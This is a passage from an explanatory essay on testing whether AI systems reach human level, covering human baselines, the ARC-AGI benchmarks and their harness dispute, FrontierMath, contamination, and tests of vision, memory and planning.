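ARC-AGI-1, the original set of visual puzzles, provides better evidence for the general pattern. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that people recruited through Mechanical Turk solved an average of 47.8% of the public evaluation puzzles at the first attempt, but 95.8% of the puzzles were each solved by at least one person. With three attempts, the figures were 64.2% and 98.8%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the technical report on the benchmark's successor, reports that the first two people tested on a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. It also notes that human scores vary with the participants,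 their motivation, the time limit and the interface.

The action baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is the median among testers who completed the level, so it isn't the average person's either. If five of the ten testers complete a level, in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 actions, the baseline is 30, and the five who failed have no effect on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says in its summary that the model used fewer actions than the "median tested human" on 96% of levels. On those levels, it beat the median among people who completed them, which is a harder comparison.

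### Time, instructions and tools

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to be tested with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. Even then, a test may count some resources and ignore others. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions in the game but not the reasoning before them, so a model could think for an hour before each move without losing points. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how much experience a system needs in order to learn, as Chollet proposed. An employer would also want to know how long the system took and how much it cost to run.

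The humans cost less per game than GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in the set that ARC Prize uses for such tests. If both sides had been limited to $20 a game, the result might have been different.

Instructions can also change a result, as the persona prompt did for GPT-4.5 in the Turing test. In ARC-AGI-3, a model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to reply, which keeps the comparison with uninstructed people reasonably fair. People also need a reason to try, because participants who get the same pay whether they think hard or guess may score below their ability, which would give the system an easier baseline to beat.

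Tools are the most contentious condition. In one experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes and another to predict where the guards would go. The human participants could not run code and had no scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Testing the model or the whole system

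Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, partly because that is what people will use. They also think isolating the model will become increasingly impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. They point out that the human brain has specialised systems too, so being made of parts is not unique to machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that "capability contortions", such as using tools to make up for poor memory, can hide what a system lacks. They argue that external search conceals two separate weaknesses. A model may be unable to reliably recall what it learned in training, and it may have no lasting memory of its own experiences that it can update. A search engine can supply a missing fact, but not months of familiarity with a particular colleague. Testers who mistake such workarounds for real abilities may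 misjudge when AGI will arrive.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't insist that a single model do everything. They suggest that long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings. They object to substitutes that do only part of the job, and a long enough test could show whether a particular aid has this fault. If a system with searchable notes can apply a correction it received three weeks and 500 conversations ago, without a reminder, the notes are an adequate substitute for memory. If it can do so for an afternoon but not for a month, the notes are only a partial substitute and the objection applies to that system.

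The ARC Prize Foundation worries instead that a harness can contain the intelligence of the people who built it. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with one of the harnesses. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness supplied a strategy that worked for some games, so the 97.1% isn't evidence that the model learns new games well.

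Testers who rule out harnesses designed for the test must still decide whether to allow general-purpose features. ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. In one, every model has the same basic interface and must select which notes to carry forward. In the other, a model can also use its provider's features for preserving hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations. These features raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The first condition is better for comparing models from different companies, and the second is closer to what customers get. Anyone who reports only one result should say which condition it came from.

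### Does "human" name a standard at all?

Some researchers reject the comparison with humans altogether. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" rather than a definition. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. Nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine the results, or how much time and computing power to allow.

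The three verdicts on the contract test show that Majumdar is right about the phrase on its own, but a tester can supply what is missing by naming the people, the tasks and the conditions. Majumdar similarly proposes that a claim that a system is AGI must specify the tasks, how often each occurs, the measure of performance and the resources allowed. For example, other people can check the claim that a system is "better than the median adult at these 100 questions, in two hours, without a search engine".

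Majumdar also argues that a system can lose its AGI status after an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks. This can happen to a system that barely passes. If the pass mark is 90% and the system scores exactly 90%, replacing 1% of the tasks with ones it can't do will make it fail. But its score will fall by at most one percentage point, so testers can avoid most of the problem by reporting the score as well as whether it passed. A small change to every task is a bigger problem, because a system may answer familiar questions correctly and fail when the wording changes. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend rephrasing the questions.

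### Are humans general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that humans are not general either. They argue that evolution fitted people to a limited range of tasks, and that people can't perceive their own blind spots. One of their examples is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time, though programs on ordinary computers play far better. Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, so a definition that treats human ability as general intelligence is inconsistent.

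Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that, but say it wouldn't help much even if it were true, because real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

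They have the stronger argument on that last point, since a test compares a system with people who have ordinary lifespans. But their objection applies more to the word "general" than to the comparison. A hospital can ask whether a system does what its doctors do without assuming that doctors are general. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about words, and reply that the wording matters when it defines a field's goal. If researchers aim only to copy people, they may neglect valuable abilities that people lack.

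One proposal is to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps in what humans can do. Testers would still have to decide which tasks are important and which humans the system has to exceed. A system that learned to play chess better than a club champion but worse than Magnus Carlsen would pass or fail depending on which of them it was compared with.

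## Testing verbal, nonverbal and mathematical reasoning

Once a tester has chosen the abilities and the comparison group, reasoning is a natural place to start, because schools and psychologists have been writing tests of it for more than a century. AI systems have also improved at it very quickly. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 (2023) earned none of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning and four of the ten for mathematics. GPT-5 (2025) earned seven points for on-the-spot reasoning and all ten for mathematics.

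### Deduction and theory of mind

Most verbal reasoning tests include deduction, which means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. In one example, Chen, Liu and Wang each come from a different city (Beijing, Shanghai or Chengdu) and each have a different degree (a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate). The test-taker must use four more facts to work out who is from Shanghai and has a master's degree.

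1. Liu is from Chengdu.
2. The person from Beijing has the doctorate.
3. Chen does not have the doctorate.
4. Chen has a higher degree than Liu.

Chen can't be from Chengdu, because Liu is from there, and can't be from Beijing, because the person from Beijing has the doctorate. So Chen is from Shanghai, and Wang is from Beijing and has the doctorate. Chen and Liu have the bachelor's and the master's, and Chen has the higher degree, so the answer is Chen.

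A system that picked a name at random would be right a third of the time, so testers need many such puzzles. They can also change a premise so that nobody fits the description. If Liu has a higher degree than Chen, for example, Liu has the master's and the puzzle has no answer. A system that has only learned to answer these puzzles with a name will still give one.

Hendrycks and colleagues also count theory of mind as reasoning, and the usual test of it is a story about a false belief. A bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside. She reads the label, and the system has to predict what she expects to find. A right answer might be weak evidence of theory of mind. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam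 would expect chocolate.

Michal Kosinski used a stricter design in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each of his 40 tasks had one story about a false belief, three similar stories in which the belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it handled all eight stories correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds had in earlier studies. A model with a 50% chance on each story would get all eight right only once in 256 attempts, so GPT-4 was not guessing.

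### Giving AI systems an IQ test

Psychologists often measure adult intelligence with the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which gives separate scores for verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The average score is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy and colleagues adapted the scale's tasks for several language models, some of which could also process images, and compared the models' results with the scores of the human population.

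| Part of the test | Models' percentile among people | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 98th or higher | 131 or higher |
| Working memory (most models) | 99.5th or higher | 139 or higher |
| Perceptual reasoning (models that process images) | 0.1st to 10th | 54 to 81 |

An average of these scores would be close to meaningless. The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because the test relies on human limitations. Repeating digits backwards is hard for people because they have to hold the digits in mind, but a language model has them in its input, like a person reading them from paper. Defining unusual words is a good sign of intelligence in people because they learn words gradually from reading and conversation, whereas a language model has trained on whole dictionaries. The low scores are easier to interpret, since a model that can't see how the pieces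 of a pattern fit together lacks an ability that nearly everyone has. But those scores come from models that are now two years old, and later ones are much better with images.

Perceptual reasoning tests often include matrix puzzles. A typical one is a three-by-three grid with the last cell empty. If the top row has one, two and three circles, the middle row one, two and three squares, and the bottom row one and two triangles, the missing cell needs three triangles. Harder puzzles combine several rules. For example, a shape might rotate along the rows while its colour changes down the columns.

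In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replaced the shapes with digits so that a model without vision could take the test, and reported that GPT-3 did better than university students. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell moved the puzzles' empty cell away from the bottom right corner. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did clearly worse. The position of the empty cell doesn't affect the rule, so the models were partly relying on the usual layout.

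### The first two ARC benchmarks

Each puzzle in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help much. The solver sees a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that links them. Suppose a red ring gains a yellow centre in the first pair. In the second, a larger ring gains one too, but an open C-shape stays the same. The rule is to fill closed shapes with yellow. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

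ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format but combines more rules. For example, a key in one corner might pair each colour with a shape, and the solver has to understand the key before changing anything else. The developers wanted harder puzzles partly because entrants in a 2020 contest had together solved 49% of a private set of the old puzzles, mainly by having a computer try huge numbers of possible rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each new puzzle was still solved by at least two members of the public, without any training.

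AI systems took years to do well on the first benchmark but little more than a year on the second. The winner of the 2020 contest solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 75% at $200 a puzzle and 88% at more than $1,000 a puzzle. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro could match the 75% for 49 cents a puzzle. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% for the Anthropic model of that name, and OpenAI reports 98.5% for its own GPT-6 Astra.

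On ARC-AGI-2, the best models scored below 5% when the benchmark came out in March 2025. That December, ARC Prize put Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, for $2.20 a puzzle. The company Poetiq reached 54% with software that checked and revised Gemini 3 Pro's answers. Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026.

### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with 135 games. A player might press a key, see a small square move, and discover that it can't pass through grey cells. Touching a blue cell might open a gap in a wall, which suggests that reaching the gap is the goal. ARC Prize divides what the player must do into exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning a route to it. Later levels add rules to the ones the player has already learned.

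The squared scoring rule heavily penalizes extra actions. In an example from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 earns 1%. Later levels also carry more weight. If a game had six levels with weights from 1 to 6, a model that played the first three perfectly and then got stuck would earn 6 of the 21 points, or 29%. A model can therefore solve some levels and still score 1% if it takes many more actions than a person.

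| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-3 score, standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.8 | After GPT-5.5 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation changed its standard prompt to invite models to carry information forward, but did not retest six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. The human standard also changed, from the second-best of ten first-time players at launch to what ARC Prize now describes as the median of those who completed the level. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, a model that took 30 would score 44% by the first standard and 100% by the second. Changes like these can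 double a tiny score, as when Opus 4.6 went from 0.25% to 0.50% in ARC Prize's April 2026 revision of its paper, but they can't explain a rise to 62.7%.

Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend in July continued, saturation would come at the end of the year. Saturation came in September on one of the two harnesses that ARC Prize now uses.

### The harness dispute

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI, which said the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. The model reasoned privately before each action, but the harness then discarded that reasoning and kept only a record of the moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out a new plan each time. Once the conversation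 exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and replaced the deletions with *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation into a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize had kept its harness plain so that all models would face the same conditions and the models' weaknesses would be easy to see. But The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted part of the complaint. He ruled out any harness that developers had made for the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He said general settings that any customer could use were acceptable, even if they differed between companies, as long as testers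 reported the settings and the cost.

When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize published its results with both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and the Provider Adapter adds OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize tested the model with each at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

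| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

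Memory between moves mattered more than the effort setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with no reasoning effort than on the standard harness with maximum effort. A model using no reasoning effort should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the fuller game history probably accounts for much of the difference. The adapter also cost less at every effort level. When both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, the adapter was about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

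The choice of harness affects how large the improvement over earlier models seems. Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done this. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, still an eightfold increase in about two months. OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol isn't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's scores, because it came from the public games, while ARC Prize used a set that it keeps off the internet.

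OpenAI has the better argument about comparing models with people. The human players had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter is closer to their conditions in this respect. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it believes a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. That is a reasonable requirement for a general system, but it means the test measures note-taking as well as reasoning, and a model that understood a game perfectly could still lose because it wrote down the wrong things.

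### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

GPT-6 Astra translated the games into a compact notation of its own rather than relying on brute force. Entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

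Even so, ARC Prize says it is not claiming that the model is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses each benchmark to look for gaps between AI systems and that standard. Because people can solve the games, a low score reveals a gap, but a high score shows only that that gap has closed. The games are also more limited than ordinary life, because each has a fixed goal and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. A new manager trying to improve a struggling restaurant has to decide what "improve" means, and may do the same thing twice with different results.

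ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before seeing the scores, that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system is AGI. It is now considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

### From school problems to FrontierMath

Mathematics is easier to mark than most reasoning, because an answer is usually right or wrong. The simplest problems are arithmetic word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models school problems with irrelevant details added. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Some models subtracted five and answered 185. Details like this cut the accuracy of some models by as much as 65%, though all the models tested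 date from 2024 or earlier.

FrontierMath is at the difficult end of the scale. The research organisation Epoch AI asked mathematicians to write new problems, the hardest of which can take specialists days. A computer can check each answer, and the answers, such as very large numbers, are hard to guess. Epoch AI's *Is AI already superhuman on FrontierMath?* (2025) describes a competition in which eight teams, made up of about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, had four and a half hours to solve 23 of these problems. The average team solved 19%, and the teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that any team got right. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%, more than the average team but less than the teams combined.

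Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, came out in July 2025 with 50 problems. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology publication QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). In June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September. According to QbitAI, the model also solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

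The first and last of those scores come from different sets of problems, but the drop from 50 problems to 43 explains little of the rise. About 5% of 50 is two or three problems, which would still be only 5 to 7% of 43. The more serious limitation is that a system needs only the final answer, so it might calculate some small cases, spot a pattern and extend it without proving that the pattern continues. Mathematicians find this useful too, but they don't accept the result as a theorem until somebody has proved it.

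### Contamination, shortcuts and faulty questions

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. People were unconsciously changing their posture when Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping when he saw the change. Pfungst had to remove this cue to discover the problem, because Hans would have kept answering correctly if he had only been given more sums of the same kind.

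The transparent bag, the moved gap in the matrix and the small kiwis do the same for language models. Each change leaves the problem about as easy for a person who understands it, so a sharp fall in a model's score suggests that the model was using a shortcut. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts and found a similar weakness in the games, where the models sometimes mistook a new game for a familiar one. But solving the altered problems is weaker evidence once they are well known, because a newer model may have seen them in its training data.

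To guard against contamination, ARC Prize reports record scores only on unpublished question sets, as *ARC Prize 2025* explains. But secret questions don't help if a developer trains a model on thousands of similar ones. Opus 5 was the first leading model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Anthropic has not explained the model's sudden lead, but ARC Prize attributed it to better logical reasoning.

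Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of puzzle games, offers a partial check. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and another company's Kimi K3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his results can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. They do suggest that some of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 was specific to that type of game.

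Faulty questions usually make a system look worse than it is. If 10 of 50 answers in a marking key are wrong, a perfect mathematician will score 80%. Faulty questions can also reveal contamination, because a system that scores 98% with the same key must be reproducing mistakes, most likely learned from the key. Epoch AI's corrections therefore matter to GPT-6 Astra's result, since a score near 100% would have been suspicious if many answers in the key were wrong.

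Published scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the questions. The Next Web reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the FrontierMath score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run. A three-point lead for one company's model over another's may therefore not reflect a difference in ability.

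GPT-6 Astra's results are strong evidence that it can learn the rules of small, predictable games and find exact answers to extremely difficult mathematical questions, but weaker evidence about other kinds of problems. It first scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The model it replaced had the same score, despite the eightfold rise on ARC-AGI-3. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private questions, and by 7 September GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Fable 5.1. This suggests that some of the older tests had probably been too easy to show the improvement.

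## Testing perception, memory and planning

Most tests of reasoning present the problem in words, symbols or small grids. Outside an exam, people usually have to see or hear a problem before they can think about it. They also have to remember what they agreed last week, and keep to a plan for hours while things change. Systems that do extremely well on exams can be much weaker at perception, memory and planning.

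### Recognising, counting and rotating

Vision is worth 10 points on the list by Hendrycks and colleagues. In a recognition test, the system has to name an everyday object, sometimes from a distorted picture, or find the odd one out. In a counting test, it might have to say how many people are in a photograph, counting each person once even where people overlap.

In a mental rotation test, the system sees a shape and several candidates, and has to pick the candidate that is the same shape rotated. Mirror images make good wrong answers because a verbal description of the shape often fits its mirror image equally well. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that people took longer to answer when the angle between the shapes was larger, as if they were turning one of them in their heads. In a related test, the system has to pick the flat pattern of squares that can't fold into a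 cube.

Tests of spatial layout measure whether a system can tell where things are in relation to each other, such as whether the refrigerator is on your left or right when you face the kitchen window. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as working memory, because the system has to hold the room's layout in memory.

GPT-4 earned no points for vision, and GPT-5 earned four, two for perception and two for generating images and videos. It earned nothing for visual reasoning, which includes mental rotation, or for finding its way through a complex picture such as a maze.

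### Comparing models with children

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests basic visual skills with 388 questions of 22 types. It draws the question types from children's textbooks and tests of visual development, and excludes pictures that require much reading or cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 49.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%.

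| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a line among others | 100% | 83% |
| Choose the correct view of a 3D object | 94% | 67% |
| Count matching patterns | 93% | 61% |
| Predict the result of folding paper | 96% | 50% |
| Solve a maze | 95% | 30% |
| Count the blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 21% |

Counting stacked blocks is hard partly because some are hidden, and the solver has to work out that they must be there to hold up the others.

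Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points worse than the six-year-olds. That gap is only four questions, and all the children came from one school, so matching a model to an exact age means little. The comparison with adults is more reliable because the adults answered all 388 questions.

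Chen and colleagues think that the models lose visual detail by turning pictures into words. In one puzzle, tangled lines connected three pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described each route as a series of turns, switched lines at a crossing, and put two of the items in the wrong bins. A person would follow the line by eye. To see whether models did better when they could draw their answers, the researchers gave 280 of the questions to image generators. The best one solved 18.3% overall and none of the mazes. Drawing did not easily fix the problem, though the image generators were different models and may have had other weaknesses.

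Other comparisons with children have not required models to interpret images. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which also compares models with children, notes that psychologists usually use picture books to test children's understanding of other people's beliefs, whereas most such tests of language models use only text. A model that matches six-year-olds on written stories might therefore do worse with picture books.

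### Newer models and harder pictures

The models in that study are now old. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 2,876 questions in *HumanSightBench*. They kept a question only if three people independently got it right and nobody could answer it without the picture. They then removed questions that models could already answer easily.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 65.6%, compared with 37.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did well at following lines (84%) and recognising mirror images (80%), but scored only 27.5% at counting, which was still the best of the eight models. In one picture, 106 rings were exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and its three counts were 56, 78 and 121.

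These scores can overstate a model's accuracy on a single attempt, because a model got credit if any of its three attempts was right. A model with a 30% chance on every attempt would fail all three 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so it would score 66%, but the actual chance varies between questions. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 22%, if it never solved a question more than once, to 65.6%, if it solved the same questions every time.

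The selection of questions makes the models look worse. People score 100% because Su and colleagues removed every question that any of the three people got wrong, and models score low partly because the researchers also removed the questions that models found easy. The results are good evidence that some tasks are easy for people and hard for the best models, but they can't show how often a model would misread an ordinary photograph. They also can't be compared with the BabyVision results, because the questions and scoring differ.

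Selection may also help explain why counting results vary so much between benchmarks. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), the best model averaged 57% at counting. But the test had only 21 counting questions, so a reasonable margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

### Hearing

Hearing is also worth 10 points on the list by Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-4 had no audio abilities and scored zero. GPT-5 earned all four points for transcribing speech and two of the three for speaking, which requires a natural-sounding voice and conversation without long delays. It earned nothing for hearing the separate sounds in words, for rhythm or for music. The questions for these include whether the invented words "tref" and "gref" rhyme, whether two rhythms are the same, and which of two notes is higher.

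A transcript of speech leaves out pitch and timing. "The tickets were free" can be a statement or an astonished question, and a system that relied only on the written words would have to guess which.

### Whether human senses are necessary

A system can arguably be human-level without sight or hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues leave touch off their list because they are testing the mind, and that reason seems to apply to the other senses too. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two and later earned a university degree. On that list, she would have lost the 20 points for vision and hearing, and 8 more for working memory that involves pictures or sounds. A system that handled only text could likewise score at most 72%, however well it reasoned.

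The opposite view is that a human-level system must be able to do what most people can do, such as look into a refrigerator and notice that the milk has run out. Burnell and colleagues take this view, since they include perception among their ten faculties. They judge only what a system accomplishes, so it would not need human eyes. A laser scanner would be good enough for navigating a room if it worked as well as sight.

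As with physical abilities, whether a missing sense matters depends on whether the claim is about thinking or about doing what people do. But lacking a sense is different from using one badly. GPT-6 Astra received the picture of the rings and still miscounted them, whereas a blind person would never have received it. Spatial thinking doesn't require sight, since Marmor and Zaback found in 1976 that people blind from an early age could mentally rotate shapes they had touched. To find out why a system failed, a tester can describe the same scene in words. If the system then answers correctly, its problem is probably with seeing, and if it still fails, the problem may be with spatial reasoning.

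### Memory during a task and memory across days

Working memory holds information during a task. Long-term memory stores what someone has learned so they can use it hours or years later. A waiter uses working memory to keep an order in mind on the way to the kitchen, and long-term memory to greet a regular customer by name.

Hendrycks and colleagues test working memory for text with short tasks, such as adding 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reversing it to get 40, 30, 20, 10. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned full points for text, but GPT-5 earned only two of the eight points for tasks that involved remembering sounds or pictures, such as answering questions about a long film.

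In a test of long-term storage, the system has to use information it was given hours or days earlier. For example, a user might mention an address in the morning and ask for it in the evening, or explain a new balance sheet format on Monday and expect the system to use it for the rest of the week. Four of the ten points are for linking pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three.

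The reason is that using one of these models doesn't change it. Training sets its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and the weights stay the same during a conversation. What a user says is only part of the input for that conversation, so the next one starts without it unless other software saves it and adds it to the new input. Facts from training persist because they are in the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues separately score the ability to retrieve these facts. Both models earned four of the ten points for it and lost all four of the points for avoiding false statements.

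Many chat products now save notes about their users. A test of this memory should check whether the system can recognize outdated facts as well as find old ones. Suppose a user says on Monday that a meeting is in room 12 and on Wednesday that it has moved to room 30. On Friday, a search of the notes could find both rooms, and the system should answer with room 30. *LongMemEval* (Di Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about long chat histories. Some depend on updated facts, some require combining information from several conversations, and some are about things the user never mentioned. Accuracy fell by about 30% when commercial assistants and language models had to remember information across many conversations.

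GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved more of the model's earlier work. This is strong evidence about memory during a game but little evidence about learning over weeks, because playing a game did not change the model's weights.

In *continual learning*, a system keeps acquiring knowledge and skills after its initial training. One way to do this is to keep adjusting the weights of its neural network, but training on new material can overwrite what the network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Testers therefore have to check old skills as well as new ones. For example, they could teach a system a company's invoicing rules, check whether it follows them a week later without a reminder, and then repeat the tests it passed before the lesson. A system that learned the rules but could no longer do algebra would not have the kind of memory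 that people have.

### Planning a two-week trip

Hendrycks and colleagues give planning one point, and their example task is to plan a 14-day trip to three cities. The traveller wants to spend 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik, and has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities.

The stays add up to 16 days but fit into a 14-day trip, because the traveller flies twice and each travel day counts as a day in both the city of departure and the city of arrival (4 + 5 + 7 − 2 = 14). Since there is no direct flight between Reykjavik and Bucharest, London has to come second, which leaves two possible orders.

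| First city | Second city | Third city | Meeting in Bucharest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik, days 1–7 | London, days 7–10 | Bucharest, days 10–14 | Possible |
| Bucharest, days 1–5 | London, days 5–8 | Reykjavik, days 8–14 | Too early |

Only the first order works. GPT-5 earned the planning point and GPT-4 didn't. The solver has to realise that travel days count twice, and someone who assumed otherwise might reasonably call the trip impossible.

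More cities make such problems much harder. A traveller can visit three cities in 6 different orders, but ten cities in 3,628,800. In *NATURAL PLAN* (2024), Huaixiu Steven Zheng and colleagues found that every model they tested solved fewer than 5% of the trips with ten cities. Those models are now old, and a current model could write a program to check every order. Real plans also go wrong, which is harder for such a program to handle. ARC-AGI-3 tests planning when the player doesn't know the rules at first, but its games don't include disruptions like the airline cancelling the flight on day 7.

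### METR's time horizon

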